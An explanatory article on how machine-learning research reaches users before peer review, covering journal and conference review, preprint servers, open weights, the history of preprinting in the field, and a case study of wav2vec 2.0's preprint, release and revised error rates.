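# How machine-learning results came to be used before they are peer-reviewed: preprints, open models and public demos

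## What are preprints, peer review, open models and public demos?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most people used to learn of a new result in the field from a published paper, after other researchers had checked it. Now they often see it earlier, through a paper that its authors have put online themselves, a model that anyone can download, or a web page where visitors can try the model. Other researchers may not check the result until months later, if at all.

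In peer review, other researchers assess a paper, and a journal or conference uses their assessment to decide whether to accept it. Machine-learning researchers first moved from publishing in journals to publishing at conferences, which also review papers. Posting papers before review became normal only later. This mostly changed the order of posting and review, since many papers that are posted unreviewed are eventually reviewed.

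### What journals and conferences do with a paper

The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) handles papers in a fairly typical way for a journal. An editor-inchief looks over each submission and can reject it immediately, for instance because it is clearly below standard or outside the journal's scope. Otherwise it goes to an action editor, a researcher who knows the area. The action editor can reject the paper after writing one short review, but normally picks three reviewers, reads their reports and decides. Authors can submit at any time, and there is no fixed date for a decision, though JMLR has told authors to expect one within four to six months. Some rejections come with permission to resubmit, so a paper can go through review more than once before the journal publishes it.

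A conference reviews papers on a fixed schedule. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems and one of the largest in the field, sets one deadline for everybody and limits the main text to nine pages. Reviewers say which papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign them. In 2026, reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Authors then see the reviews and answer them in writing, but they cannot revise the paper during the discussion. The area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting each paper. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final "camera-ready" version that takes the reviewers' comments into account, and at least one of them has to present the work in person.

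A conference paper gets one round of review. If it is rejected, the authors have to start again at another venue or wait a year. NeurIPS and JMLR both forbid submitting a paper to several venues at once.

NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. A preprint that names its authors can reveal them to reviewers, but NeurIPS allows such preprints and instructs reviewers not to look for them. TMLR, a sister journal of JMLR, gives its reviewers the same instruction. JMLR itself asks for the corresponding author's name on the title page.

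In most sciences, conference talks are preliminary and journal articles are what count. Computer scientists have had to explain to their universities why their field works differently. The Computing Research Association made an early attempt in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo for the committees that make those decisions. It gave three reasons why researchers who build and test systems prefer conferences. A conference paper took about seven months to appear in print, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five reviews instead of two or three. Its authors could also present the work to their peers. The association was arguing a case, and its figures came from a 1994 book, so they describe the 1990s at best. It also acknowledged that conference papers had tight page limits and left little time for polishing.

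Peer-reviewed conferences are still the primary place to publish computing research, on par with journals or preferred to them, according to Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, written for the same association. They mention acceptance rates below 20%. A conference paper in machine learning is therefore a full publication, and most authors don't need to follow it with a journal version. The journal JMLR considers work that has already appeared at a conference only if the new paper goes much deeper, and restoring proofs left out of the conference version is not enough.

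As for what reviewers are supposed to judge, the guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) list four things:

- Quality is technical soundness, meaning whether the proofs or experiments support the claims.
- Clarity covers the writing, and also whether an expert could reproduce the results from the paper.
- Significance is about whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them.
- Originality asks what is new compared with earlier work.

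Only the first of these is mainly about whether the paper is right. A correct paper can be rejected because it adds too little. A paper can also pass review without anyone running its code. Authors submit code as supplementary material, and under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers may read that material but don't have to.

### What preprint servers check

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Sutton and Gong (2017), who studied the use of preprints in computer science, use the broader term "e-print" for any version of a paper that its authors put online, before or after acceptance. Preprint servers, the websites that store these papers, hold papers posted both before and after acceptance, so a paper on one may or may not have passed peer review.

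Machine-learning researchers mainly use the preprint server arXiv. It grew out of an email list through which the string theorist Joanne Cohn began sharing unpublished manuscripts in 1989, according to Physics Today (2026). The physicist Paul Ginsparg automated the list in 1991 and created a web repository two years later. By March 2026, arXiv was receiving more than 30,000 papers a month.

arXiv does not peer-review any of them. It has moderation, a brief screening before a paper goes up. Staff check the technical requirements, and volunteers with expertise in the subject check that the paper is in the right category and is likely to interest professional researchers. If nothing looks wrong, the volunteer does nothing and the paper appears. The recruitment page *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day's work as about ten papers in about ten minutes. A minute is long enough to see that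 something is a real research paper and not, say, a course project. Nobody can check an experiment in that time.

Under arXiv's rules, moderators may decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or one that contains plagiarised or falsified content. The Decoder reported that arXiv now also wants computer-science review articles and position papers to have passed peer review before they are submitted. But the vast majority of submissions pass moderation without delay.

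Biologists have their own server, bioRxiv, which dates from 2013 and screens somewhat more heavily. bioRxiv (2022) describes two steps. First, staff check that the manuscript is complete and within scope, and software checks it for plagiarism against material already online. Then an established researcher, working as a volunteer, considers whether the work is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. A paper claiming that tobacco does not cause cancer, for example, would prompt an internal discussion. Neither step tests whether the findings are correct. Submissions about software tools must be research articles that include data. Screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions are not posted.

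### Code, weights and demos

A release makes code, a trained model or a working service available, rather than only a paper describing it. Computer scientists were releasing their work long before today's websites existed. The Computing Research Association wrote in 1999 that letting colleagues examine and use what one has built conveys the ideas better than a journal article.

Developers who release a machine-learning model usually release its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI, for example, gave away the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Anyone with the weights, the code and a powerful enough computer can run the model without repeating the training, which can save a lot of money. People who download R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, don't pay for its training. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on training R1, on top of roughly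 $6 million for the model it is built on, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

R1 is an open model, which means that anyone can download its weights. Developers can call a model "open" without publishing everything used to make it. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data with its paper, so outsiders can run the model but can't retrace exactly how it was made.

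A model hub is a website that stores models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, with over 3 million models. It scans files for malware, and a model can have a "model card" that describes its limitations and biases. Neither the scan nor the card is a review of the research behind the model.

Many people never download a model because they can use a hosted demo, which is a web page or notebook where visitors can run the model without installing it. Hugging Face has about 2 million small apps, called Spaces, many of which let visitors do this in the browser. A notebook is a document that mixes text with code that the reader can run piece by piece. Google's free notebook service, Colab, needs no setup and gives users access to the specialised processors that machine-learning models tend to need. A biologist who has never installed a scientific program can open someone else's notebook there,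 paste in some data and press a button to run the model.

Users can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. For instance, a speech model trained on thousands of hours of recordings could learn to transcribe Welsh from a much smaller collection of Welsh speech.

A technical report is a paper that an organisation publishes about its own system, often without submitting it for peer review. OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model is a well-known example. It looks much like any other research paper, with an abstract and a reference list.

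### Four events and their order

When somebody says that a model "came out" in a certain month, they could mean that its authors posted the paper, that they released the code or weights, that the paper passed review, or that a journal or conference formally published it. A paper that passes review may still go unpublished. NeurIPS, for example, reserves the right to withdraw an acceptance if no author presents the paper.

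The table simplifies the usual order on each route. Real cases vary, especially in when the release comes.

| | Older route | Newer route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper passes review | The authors post the paper as a preprint |
| 2 | A journal or conference publishes it | The authors release code, weights or a demo, often at about the same time |
| 3 | The authors put a copy online, if they do so at all | The paper passes review, if the authors submit it |
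| 4 | The authors release the code, if they do so at all | A journal or conference publishes it |

R1 is an example of the newer route, in which researchers post first. DeepSeek released the model and posted a preprint in January 2025. The journal *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version that September, and by then people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, Scientific American reported. Downloads are not a count of users, since one person can download a model repeatedly or never run it, but people had clearly used R1 a great deal before publication. In response to the referees, the team toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety.

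The same article describes R1 as probably the first major large language model to go through peer review. This can be true only if conference review doesn't count, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 passed review at NeurIPS in 2020.

When a paper posted as a preprint later passes review, both versions stay in circulation, and readers do not always move on to the reviewed one. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that a preprint can collect more citations and downloads than the reviewed version. They ask authors to link the two and to tell people about the final one.

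"Unreviewed" can mean that a paper is still waiting for its reviews, that reviewers have read and rejected it, or that its authors never submitted it anywhere, as with many technical reports.

A rejection is limited evidence about a paper's quality. Reviewers reject papers for being unoriginal as well as for being wrong, and JMLR can reject a paper simply because it has no suitable editor for it. Authors often submit a rejected paper to the next conference, which may accept it. An unsubmitted paper may also be good, but no outside reviewer or editor has assessed it.

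Outsiders often cannot tell which of these applies. Most conferences keep their reviewing confidential, as Sutton and Gong note. NeurIPS tells authors not to write "under review" on a public preprint, and it makes a rejected paper public, labelled as rejected, only if the authors ask within two weeks of the decision. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, cite an estimate that about 77% of computer-science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The remaining 23% or so would be a mixture of rejected papers, papers never submitted and perhaps a few still under review, but the figure alone doesn't show how many fall into each group.

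## Why did machine-learning researchers start posting papers before review?

Machine-learning researchers first left subscription journals for free journals and conferences because they wanted papers to reach readers cheaply and quickly. Then, mostly in the 2010s, many began posting papers on arXiv before a conference had decided whether to accept them.

### From subscription journals to free ones

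The field's leading journal in the 1990s was *Machine Learning*, which the publisher Kluwer sold by subscription. On 8 October 2001, forty members of its editorial board announced that they had resigned. Jordan (2001) set out their reasons in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. A university paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and an individual paid $120, and none of the money went to authors. The group wrote that a commercial publisher had been useful fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, but that authors could now reach readers over the internet and the fees mainly kept out people who could not pay.

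The forty urged colleagues to send their papers to JMLR instead. JMLR kept peer review but put every article on its website for free and let authors keep the copyright.

Gavaghan reported in *The future's bright, the future's online* that Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT founded JMLR in the spring of 2000, more than a year before members of the *Machine Learning* board walked out. Some of the board stayed, and Robert Holte, the journal's executive editor, said on their behalf that there was enough good research for two journals.

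Holte (2001) also disputed the complaint about access in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*. He pointed out that Kluwer's website offered each paper free for about six months, from acceptance until it appeared in print, and that authors could keep a copy on their own web pages. Kluwer (2001) added that it encouraged authors to post their papers before publication as well as after. The two sides still disagreed about whether the journal itself should be permanently free.

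A similar dispute broke out in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the forty from 2001, coordinated a petition whose signatories promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. It gathered 2,160 signatures between a Saturday evening and the following Tuesday morning, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By 15 May it had about 3,000, according to the magazine *Science*, as cited in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

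The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors to publish. Dietterich argued that some universities can afford neither kind of fee. Others worried about the Nature name. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, said it plays an outsized role in career decisions in other fields. Springer Nature replied that selective journals are expensive to run, and that it was fairer to spread the cost over many readers than to charge a few authors. Times Higher Education reported both arguments in *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). The number of signatures doesn't show how many people kept their pledge. But by then researchers had little need of a new subscription journal, because nearly all the places where they published were already free to read.

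Most of those places were conferences. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalled that researchers had once valued conferences for their speed. By then, the field had switched to them almost completely.

### From conferences to arXiv

Conferences were quick only for the papers they accepted. A rejected paper could be resubmitted for several more deadlines, a cycle Sutton and Gong call "conference ping-pong".

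Researchers who wanted to avoid the wait could have done so for years. In 1998 arXiv, the computing society ACM and others set up a computer science repository that became part of arXiv. Sutton and Gong found that few people used it in its first decade. Researchers tended to put papers on their own home pages, even though the repository, unlike a home page, let readers sign up for alerts about new papers.

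Yann LeCun of New York University made the best-known case for changing how computer science reviews papers. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a pamphlet that Sutton and Gong date to 2009, he argued that selective conferences favour small improvements to established methods and delay new ideas by months or years. One of his examples was SIFT, a method for recognising objects in images. Its inventor, David Lowe, submitted early versions to two computer-vision conferences around 1997 and 1998, and both rejected them. One of the conferences accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. A journal published the full method in 2004, and according to LeCun it was the most cited paper in all of engineering in 2005. LeCun picked this example because the paper later succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers delay good work or stop bad work.

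LeCun proposed separating the spreading of papers from the judging of them:

- Authors would post a paper in a public repository as soon as they thought it was ready. Others could cite it at once, and the authors could revise it under numbered versions.
- Any "reviewing entity" could then review it. This might be a journal's editorial board, a conference committee or a single person, and several could rate the same paper.
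- The reviews would be public, and other papers could cite them. Readers would rate the reviews, so that careful reviewers built up a reputation.

LeCun compared the system to a stock exchange. Reviewing entities would compete to spot the best papers first, as investors do with shares. If one of them refused to review a paper, its authors would lose little, because anyone could already read it.

Researchers debated this plan and several others at NIPS (now NeurIPS), and John Langford summarized the discussion in *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* on his blog, hunch.net. The main objection concerned double-blind review, since arXiv has no anonymous submissions. Hanna Wallach argued that hiding authors' names matters most for people who are unknown or work at unknown institutions. LeCun answered that it removes only one kind of bias. Reviewers can still mark a paper down for its non-native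 English or for failing to cite them, and he thought they would do this less if reviews were public.

In the comments below the post, someone suggested that NIPS should require authors to put a paper on arXiv before submitting it. Another objected that this could damage the careers of students, who need to be able to get a first paper reviewed without its flaws being permanently attached to their names. Someone else replied that supervisors should catch flawed papers before busy reviewers have to read them.

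LeCun soon had a chance to try the idea at a new conference, ICLR, which he and Bengio announced in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*. It was mainly for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Bengio and LeCun called its publication process novel, and ICLR's *Publication Model* repeats whole sentences from LeCun's pamphlet. Authors first posted their paper on arXiv and sent the organisers a link. The organisers appointed anonymous reviewers and published their reviews, and anyone else could comment under their real name. Authors could revise the paper as often as they liked, though the committee did not promise to consider changes made after its decision date.

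ICLR required researchers to post their papers before review. Deep-learning researchers were already relying heavily on arXiv, and some papers there had started whole lines of research before formal publication, as KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) described. Sutton and Gong noticed that a paper's follow-up sometimes appeared in the same conference session as the paper itself. But ICLR's organisers did not keep all of LeCun's model, and by 2017 they were preparing to switch to double-blind review.

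### How common posting before review became

Sutton and Gong measured how far the habit of posting papers on arXiv had spread by 2017. They searched arXiv for 82,427 papers published since 2007 by 63 selective conferences in 25 areas of computer science. They counted a match only if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one name. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that their method found about 94% of the papers that were on arXiv.

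The share of papers posted on arXiv rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. The share was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but close to zero in some other areas.

Some of these papers were posted only after acceptance, so Sutton and Gong compared posting dates with when 17 conferences told authors their decisions. About 56% of the papers on arXiv had been posted before the decision. The table covers five of the conferences.

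| Conference in 2017 | Field | Accepted papers | On arXiv | On arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 427 | 65% | 48% |
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | 98 | 64% | 50% |
| ACL | Language processing | 290 | 46% | 9% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 661 | 25% | 12% |
| SIGIR | Information retrieval | 77 | 21% | 0% |

Almost half of ACL's papers were on arXiv, but few had been posted there before ACL decided whether to accept them. The conferences' rules may partly explain this. ICML had allowed preprints for several years, whereas ACL required authors to declare them and rejected papers without review if their preprints were undeclared. SIGIR asked authors not to post during review. AAAI made the same request, but many of its authors seem not to have known.

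The true figures for 2017 were probably somewhat higher, because Sutton and Gong looked only at arXiv and matched titles strictly. They could study only accepted papers, so the results may not hold for rejected ones. About a third of the conferences had no data yet for 2017, and ICML is the only machine-learning conference with a figure for that year.

The newest count is in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026). Ritzert needed the source files that authors upload to arXiv to build an online ranking of methods, and so checked how many papers had them. In each year from 2022 to 2024, between 79% and 84% of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers had an arXiv version. That is well above ICML's 65% in 2017, though the two counts used different databases and ways of matching papers. The share barely changed over those three years, so it may have levelled off. Ritzert did not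 record whether authors posted before or after acceptance.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from arXiv instead and checked how many of its papers later passed review. Their paper, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, is the source of the 77% estimate in the previous section. It covers 141,961 computer-science papers first posted between 2008 and 2017. About 66% had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title, according to arXiv's records and two publication databases. To find papers whose titles had changed, the researchers trained a language model to judge whether two titles belonged to the same work, which added another 11%.

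The 11% is less certain than the 66%, because the model was right in only 78% of test cases. Lin and colleagues also use "preprint" for everything on arXiv, including papers uploaded after publication, so 77% is not exactly the success rate of papers posted before review. One of the unpublished papers, ADADELTA, which describes a method for training neural networks, still had over 3,000 citations.

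The share of posted papers that were published fell over the decade. Lin and colleagues say this happened because the number of posted papers grew faster than the number of published ones, rising from under 5,000 in 2008 to over 30,000 in 2017. Part of the fall may also be due to timing. They collected their data in the second half of 2019, so papers from 2017 had had far less time to get through review than papers from 2008.

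All of these studies count papers. None of them measures how much of the reading or use of a result happens before review.

### The reasons researchers give

The most direct evidence of researchers' motives is a 2025 interview study by Zhou and colleagues. They interviewed 15 people for about an hour each, all of whom work on AI, human-computer interaction (how people use computers) or both. Seven were PhD students and five were professors. Five of the fifteen posted all their papers, and two had never posted any.

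Nine called preprinting a norm in their field. One had picked it up from a supervisor without discussing it. Another had learned the opposite norm in biotechnology, where a supervisor would not allow a master's thesis to be posted on a preprint server.

Thirteen mentioned visibility. A big conference publishes many papers at once, and an author who posts earlier has less competition for readers. One professor found that a PhD applicant had already read one of her preprints and wanted to discuss it at the interview. Authors who wait also risk losing citations, because people writing papers now will cite whatever is already available. One student described arXiv as a kind of insurance against this.

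Thirteen also talked about the pace of the field, and some feared that someone else would publish the same idea first. One remembered two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. If either team had waited for a conference, it would have seemed to be following the other. A dated preprint helps researchers get credit for having a result first. Conference rules can strengthen this motive. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that it treated arXiv papers the same as published ones when deciding which earlier work a submission had to be compared with.

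Researchers, especially younger ones, also gave career reasons for posting early. One PhD student said that employers want to see work that is still under review, and that even one paper matters for a beginner.

Dissatisfaction with peer review was another reason. Seven people complained about how long review takes, and eleven about its quality or strictness. They described short reviews and reviewers from the wrong field. One professor posted papers that she thought worth discussing even if reviewers might reject them. But some people who distrusted review also had doubts about preprints. Ten people worried that nobody checks what goes on a preprint server, though some of them regularly used one.

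These counts come from only 15 people, so they can't show how common each motive is in the field or which matters most. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the group leans towards PhD students and people with strong opinions. Four of the fifteen work only on human-computer interaction. Only two had been researchers for more than eleven years, so most joined a field in which posting was already spreading, and their answers explain better why people keep posting than why they started.

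One participant's experience fits the change over time in Sutton and Gong's figures for ACL. He works on language processing and used to post papers only after acceptance. He began posting earlier after ACL dropped its rule that papers had to stay anonymous for a period before submission.

### Do early preprints and constant deadlines harm the work?

LeCun had foreseen the objection that authors would flood the repository with terrible papers. He replied in the pamphlet that they would have little reason to, because "merely posting papers will not count for anything on your CV", and that readers would ignore the bad ones.

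By 2016 Kyunghyun Cho, also at New York University, was describing a flood of submissions to arXiv in the day or two after a conference deadline, quite a few of them of low quality. Cho suspected that authors were afraid of being scooped, or assumed they could always upload a better version later. A researcher who sees an interesting title feels obliged to look, spends 10 to 30 minutes reading and then decides to wait for the next version. Worse, a paper without thorough experiments may lead readers to a wrong conclusion.

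Cho admitted doing the same and declined to take a side. The post also reported an informal poll in which about two thirds of respondents said they put their conference submissions on arXiv. Most respondents were people close to Cho, who advised readers to treat the result with caution.

The interviews give some support to Cho's worry, since people said that a preprint helped them when they applied for jobs or PhD places. If it does help, LeCun was wrong about the CV, and authors have a reason to post weak papers. Seeing a good idea a year sooner may still be worth a few wasted half-hours, but neither LeCun nor Cho measured that benefit against the wasted time.

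Bengio later put more of the blame on conferences, which had become so numerous that a research group now faces a deadline roughly every two months. Students would come to Bengio two months before a deadline and ask for an idea they could finish in time. They rush and don't check their work properly, so the papers may contain errors or add very little. Rejected papers go on to the next conference, and because reviewers' judgements vary widely, most authors who keep submitting get in eventually, after taking up many people's time. Bengio was drawing on years of helping to run these conferences and gave no data on error rates.

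Bengio did not want researchers to stop using arXiv, and argued that it now spreads ideas faster than conferences can, so conferences no longer need to be fast. Under this plan, authors could submit a paper to a journal such as JMLR whenever it was ready and improve it over several rounds of review. Conferences would choose their talks from papers the journal had accepted, including some that were a year or two old. Zoubin Ghahramani had suggested a similar pairing of a journal with a conference in *A modest proposal*, one of the plans in the earlier NIPS debate.

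NeurIPS has since adopted a small part of this. For its December 2026 meeting, it selected 88 papers that journals had already accepted: 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics* (NeurIPS, 2026). The papers are presented alongside the main programme, which still has a single deadline each year.

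## How does a preprint become a tool that others can run? The case of wav2vec 2.0

A preprint lets other researchers read about a method early, but before they can run it, someone has to write the program, train the model and release both. Facebook (now Meta) posted the preprint for its speech-recognition model wav2vec 2.0 in June 2020 and released the model in August, while NeurIPS was still reviewing the paper. By February 2021, about eight months after the preprint, a programmer could load the model with a single line of code.

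### How wav2vec 2.0 learns from speech

Speech-recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Developers usually train it on recordings transcribed by hand, and a good system needs a lot of them. According to *Wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Facebook AI's blog post announcing the model, only a few of the world's thousands of languages have enough transcribed speech.

Recordings without transcripts are much easier to find than recordings with them, so *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) splits training into two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns from recordings alone. In the second, called fine-tuning, it learns to transcribe speech using a much smaller set of recordings with transcripts.

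Pre-training is a fill-in-the-gap exercise with sound:

1. A neural network turns the recording into a series of short snippets, each 25 milliseconds long and described by a list of numbers.
2. Another part of the model assigns each snippet a "speech unit" from a fixed inventory. These units are shorter than phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Nobody tells the model what the units are, and it works out the inventory during training.
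3. The program hides about half of the snippets.
4. A transformer, a type of network that can use information from a whole sequence at once, makes a prediction for each gap from the sound around it.
5. The model has to pick the unit that belongs in the gap from a line-up that also contains wrong units, which the program takes from other gaps.

Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2*, the documentation for its version of the model, gives typical settings. In training, the model has to pick the right speech unit from 101 candidates, so a random guess would be correct about 1% of the time. Each unit combines one entry from each of two sets of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.

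The model gives every candidate in the line-up a score, *s*, for how closely it matches the prediction. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(right unit) = exp(*s* of the right unit / 0.1) ÷ the sum of exp(*s* / 0.1) over all 101 candidates

Dividing by 0.1 exaggerates small differences, so a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the right unit more probable.

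The program hides whole stretches of sound because a single missing snippet would be easy to guess from its neighbours, which overlap it. It picks 6.5% of the snippets at random as starting points and hides ten consecutive snippets from each, or about a fifth of a second. A snippet stays visible only if neither it nor any of the nine before it is chosen as a starting point. The chance of that is roughly 0.935 to the power of 10, or 51%, so about 49% of the recording is hidden.

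Some earlier methods trained a model to reconstruct the sound itself, so the model had to learn about the microphone and the room as well as the words. Facebook AI argued that a limited inventory of speech units cannot represent every kind of background noise, and so pushes the model towards the parts of the sound that matter for speech.

Because the model learns the units and how to predict them at the same time, it could make the task meaningless by using very few units. The developers therefore added a second training goal that rewards it for using more of the available units. One NeurIPS reviewer still wasn't convinced that the training ought to work in theory, although the results suggested that it did.

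After pre-training, the model can represent speech but can't transcribe it. For fine-tuning, the developers add a small output layer that predicts a letter or a blank for every snippet. There are many more snippets than letters, so the program merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. For example, "cc-aaa-t", with hyphens for blanks, becomes "cat". A blank between two identical letters prevents the program from merging them, as with the two l's in "hello".

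### What the error rates mean

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a speech recognition program by its word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a correct one, count the words the program got wrong, left out or added, and divide this total by the number of words in the correct transcript.

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the blue folder to my office before noon", and the program writes "please send a blue folder to office before noon today". It replaced "the" with "a", left out "my" and added "today". That is three errors in ten words, a word error rate of 30%. A lower rate is better, and a program that adds enough extra words can score above 100%.

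The main test for wav2vec 2.0 was LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings with a "clean" test set and a harder one called "other". When the developers fine-tuned the model on all 960 hours of transcribed speech in LibriSpeech, its word error rate was 1.8% on "clean" and 3.3% on "other".

The results with very little transcribed speech attracted more attention. Baevski and colleagues reported that the model did better with one hour of it than the best earlier system had with 100 hours, though one reviewer called the two results comparable. The final version of the paper reports word error rates of 4.8% and 8.2% on Librispeech's "clean" and "other" test sets with only ten minutes of transcribed speech. Baevski and colleagues told the reviewers that an earlier system from another paper had a word error rate of 92% with the same amount.

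The model learned from much more than ten minutes of speech, though. It was first trained on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, which would take about six years to play. It also used a language model, a separate program that estimates which sequences of words are likely. When two phrases sound alike, this program can pick the one that makes more sense.

On NeurIPS's public review page for *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), one reviewer was impressed by the error rates but doubted that the test still represented a language with few resources, because the language model had learned from the text of about 14,500 audiobooks. A language with only ten minutes of transcribed speech may not have thousands of digital books. The researchers replied that other recent work had used the same language model, and that an appendix gave results without it. The objection doesn't undermine the result for English,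 but it makes the headline figure a poor guide to what someone could achieve in a language with hardly any written texts.

### Was the model available before NeurIPS accepted the paper?

The developers released wav2vec 2.0 through fairseq, Facebook's collection of code for training models on text and speech. Fairseq's release log, copied on PyPI, a website from which programmers install Python software, lists "wav2vec2 models and code" as released in August 2020. NeurIPS (2020) sent authors its decisions the following month, on 26 September.

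| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | NeurIPS's deadline for papers |
| 20 June | The authors post the preprint |
| 6–24 July | NeurIPS reviewers assess the submissions |
| August | Facebook releases the code and weights |
| 7–13 August | Authors reply to their reviews |
| 22 September | The authors post a second version of the preprint |
| 24 September | Facebook AI announces the release in a blog post |
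| 26 September | NeurIPS notifies authors of its decisions |
| 22 October | The authors post a third version, on the day final papers are due |
| 6–12 December | NeurIPS takes place online |
| 2 February 2021 | Hugging Face adds the model to its Transformers library |

The log gives only the month, so the model became available between 26 and 56 days before the decision. Anyone with the right equipment could have used it in that time. The log doesn't record how many people did, so it can't show how much of the model's use came before acceptance.

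The blog post appeared two days before the decision. It described the release as new, so someone who had read only the post would date the release a month too late.

News of the results had spread even earlier. VentureBeat based its article *Facebook claims wav2vec 2.0 tops speech recognition performance with 10 minutes of labeled data* directly on the preprint. An invited talk at an ICML workshop that summer also covered the work.

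The paper had already been submitted to NeurIPS when the preprint went up, so it became public before peer review was finished. One reviewer listed the planned open-source release among the paper's strengths, as a reason to think that others could reproduce the work. Reviews were due in July and the code came out in August, so the reviewer had to trust that the release would happen.

According to the summary that NeurIPS published with the reviews, all the reviewers supported acceptance, and the paper was strong but needed clearer writing. One reviewer had been harsher, comparing the paper to a lab report that explained few of its design decisions and asking for tests on data that speech researchers knew better. The authors replied that LibriSpeech was among the largest datasets in the field and that other recent studies had used it too.

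### Why are there three different ten-minute results?

People who looked up the ten-minute result in 2020 could find three different answers, depending on when they looked.

| Source | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the preprint, June | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| Facebook AI's blog post, September | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Third version of the preprint, October | 4.8% | 8.2% |

ICML's *Self-supervised learning of speech representations with wav2vec*, the abstract of the workshop talk, also gives the June figures, but it labels the test sets "noisy/clean", which would mean that the model did better on the noisy recordings. The labels are almost certainly the wrong way round. The October abstract has "clean/other".

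Between June and October, the error rate fell by about a sixth on the clean recordings and almost a fifth on the others. The result with all the transcribed data also improved slightly, from 1.9/3.5 to 1.8/3.3. The September figures may come from the second version of the preprint, posted two days before the blog post.

arXiv's public history of the preprint gives the date of each version but no reason for the changes. The reviewers had asked for clearer explanations and additional tests, and none of them had questioned whether 5.7/10.1 was correct. The developers probably just trained or tuned the model better. They replaced some of the downloadable weights on 24 October, two days after posting the third version, including those of the large models that had learned from the 53,000 hours. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

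The main claim, that ten minutes of transcribed speech could be enough for a usable English system, stayed the same in all three versions. But a researcher comparing a new method with wav2vec 2.0 would need to know which figure to beat. The replacement also means that someone who downloaded the large model in September 2020 could have had different weights from someone who downloaded it in November, and a citation to the paper wouldn't show which weights they used.

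### What did each step save the user?

Someone who had only the June preprint would have needed to write the program, collect thousands of hours of recordings and pay for the pre-training. Paying for the pre-training was probably the biggest obstacle. One reviewer thought the paper described its settings carefully but still warned that the "massive computational resources" involved would make the result hard to reproduce.

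The August release removed most of this work, because users could download the pre-trained weights and go straight to fine-tuning. The project's page, *wav2vec 2.0*, also lists versions that the developers had already fine-tuned on ten minutes, 100 hours or 960 hours of English, so a person who only wanted to transcribe English didn't have to train anything.

Users still had to install fairseq and learn its commands, and they needed a suitable graphics processor to train a model of their own. This was manageable for a speech researcher but harder for a linguist with some recordings and a little programming experience. The legal terms were simple. Fairseq's MIT licence covers the weights as well as the code, and it lets people use, change and pass on both, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

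The September blog post explained the method in ordinary language, so people didn't have to start with the paper, which one reviewer had found hard to follow without looking up its references. Acceptance by NeurIPS gave readers an outside assessment of the research, including the warning about the language model, but it didn't make the model easier to run.

Hugging Face, a company separate from Facebook, then made wav2vec 2.0 much easier to use. It maintains Transformers, a free library that lets programmers use many different models through similar commands. Patrick von Platen of Hugging Face contributed a version of wav2vec 2.0, which joined the library on 2 February 2021. Programmers could now give the model's name in one line of code, and the library would download the files and set up the model. People who already used Transformers for text didn't need to learn fairseq. They still had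 to supply the recording as a list of numbers and use a tool in the library to convert the model's output into letters.

Moving a model to another library can introduce mistakes. The file history in Hugging Face's *wav2vec2-base* (2021) shows that von Platen uploaded the weights of the smaller pre-trained model on 12 February, updated them three days later, and changed them again on 10 March under the title "correct weights". It is unclear from the title what was wrong, and the problem may have been minor. However, for about a month, people could download weights that von Platen later replaced. The NeurIPS reviewers, who had assessed the paper months earlier, had no part in checking this copy.

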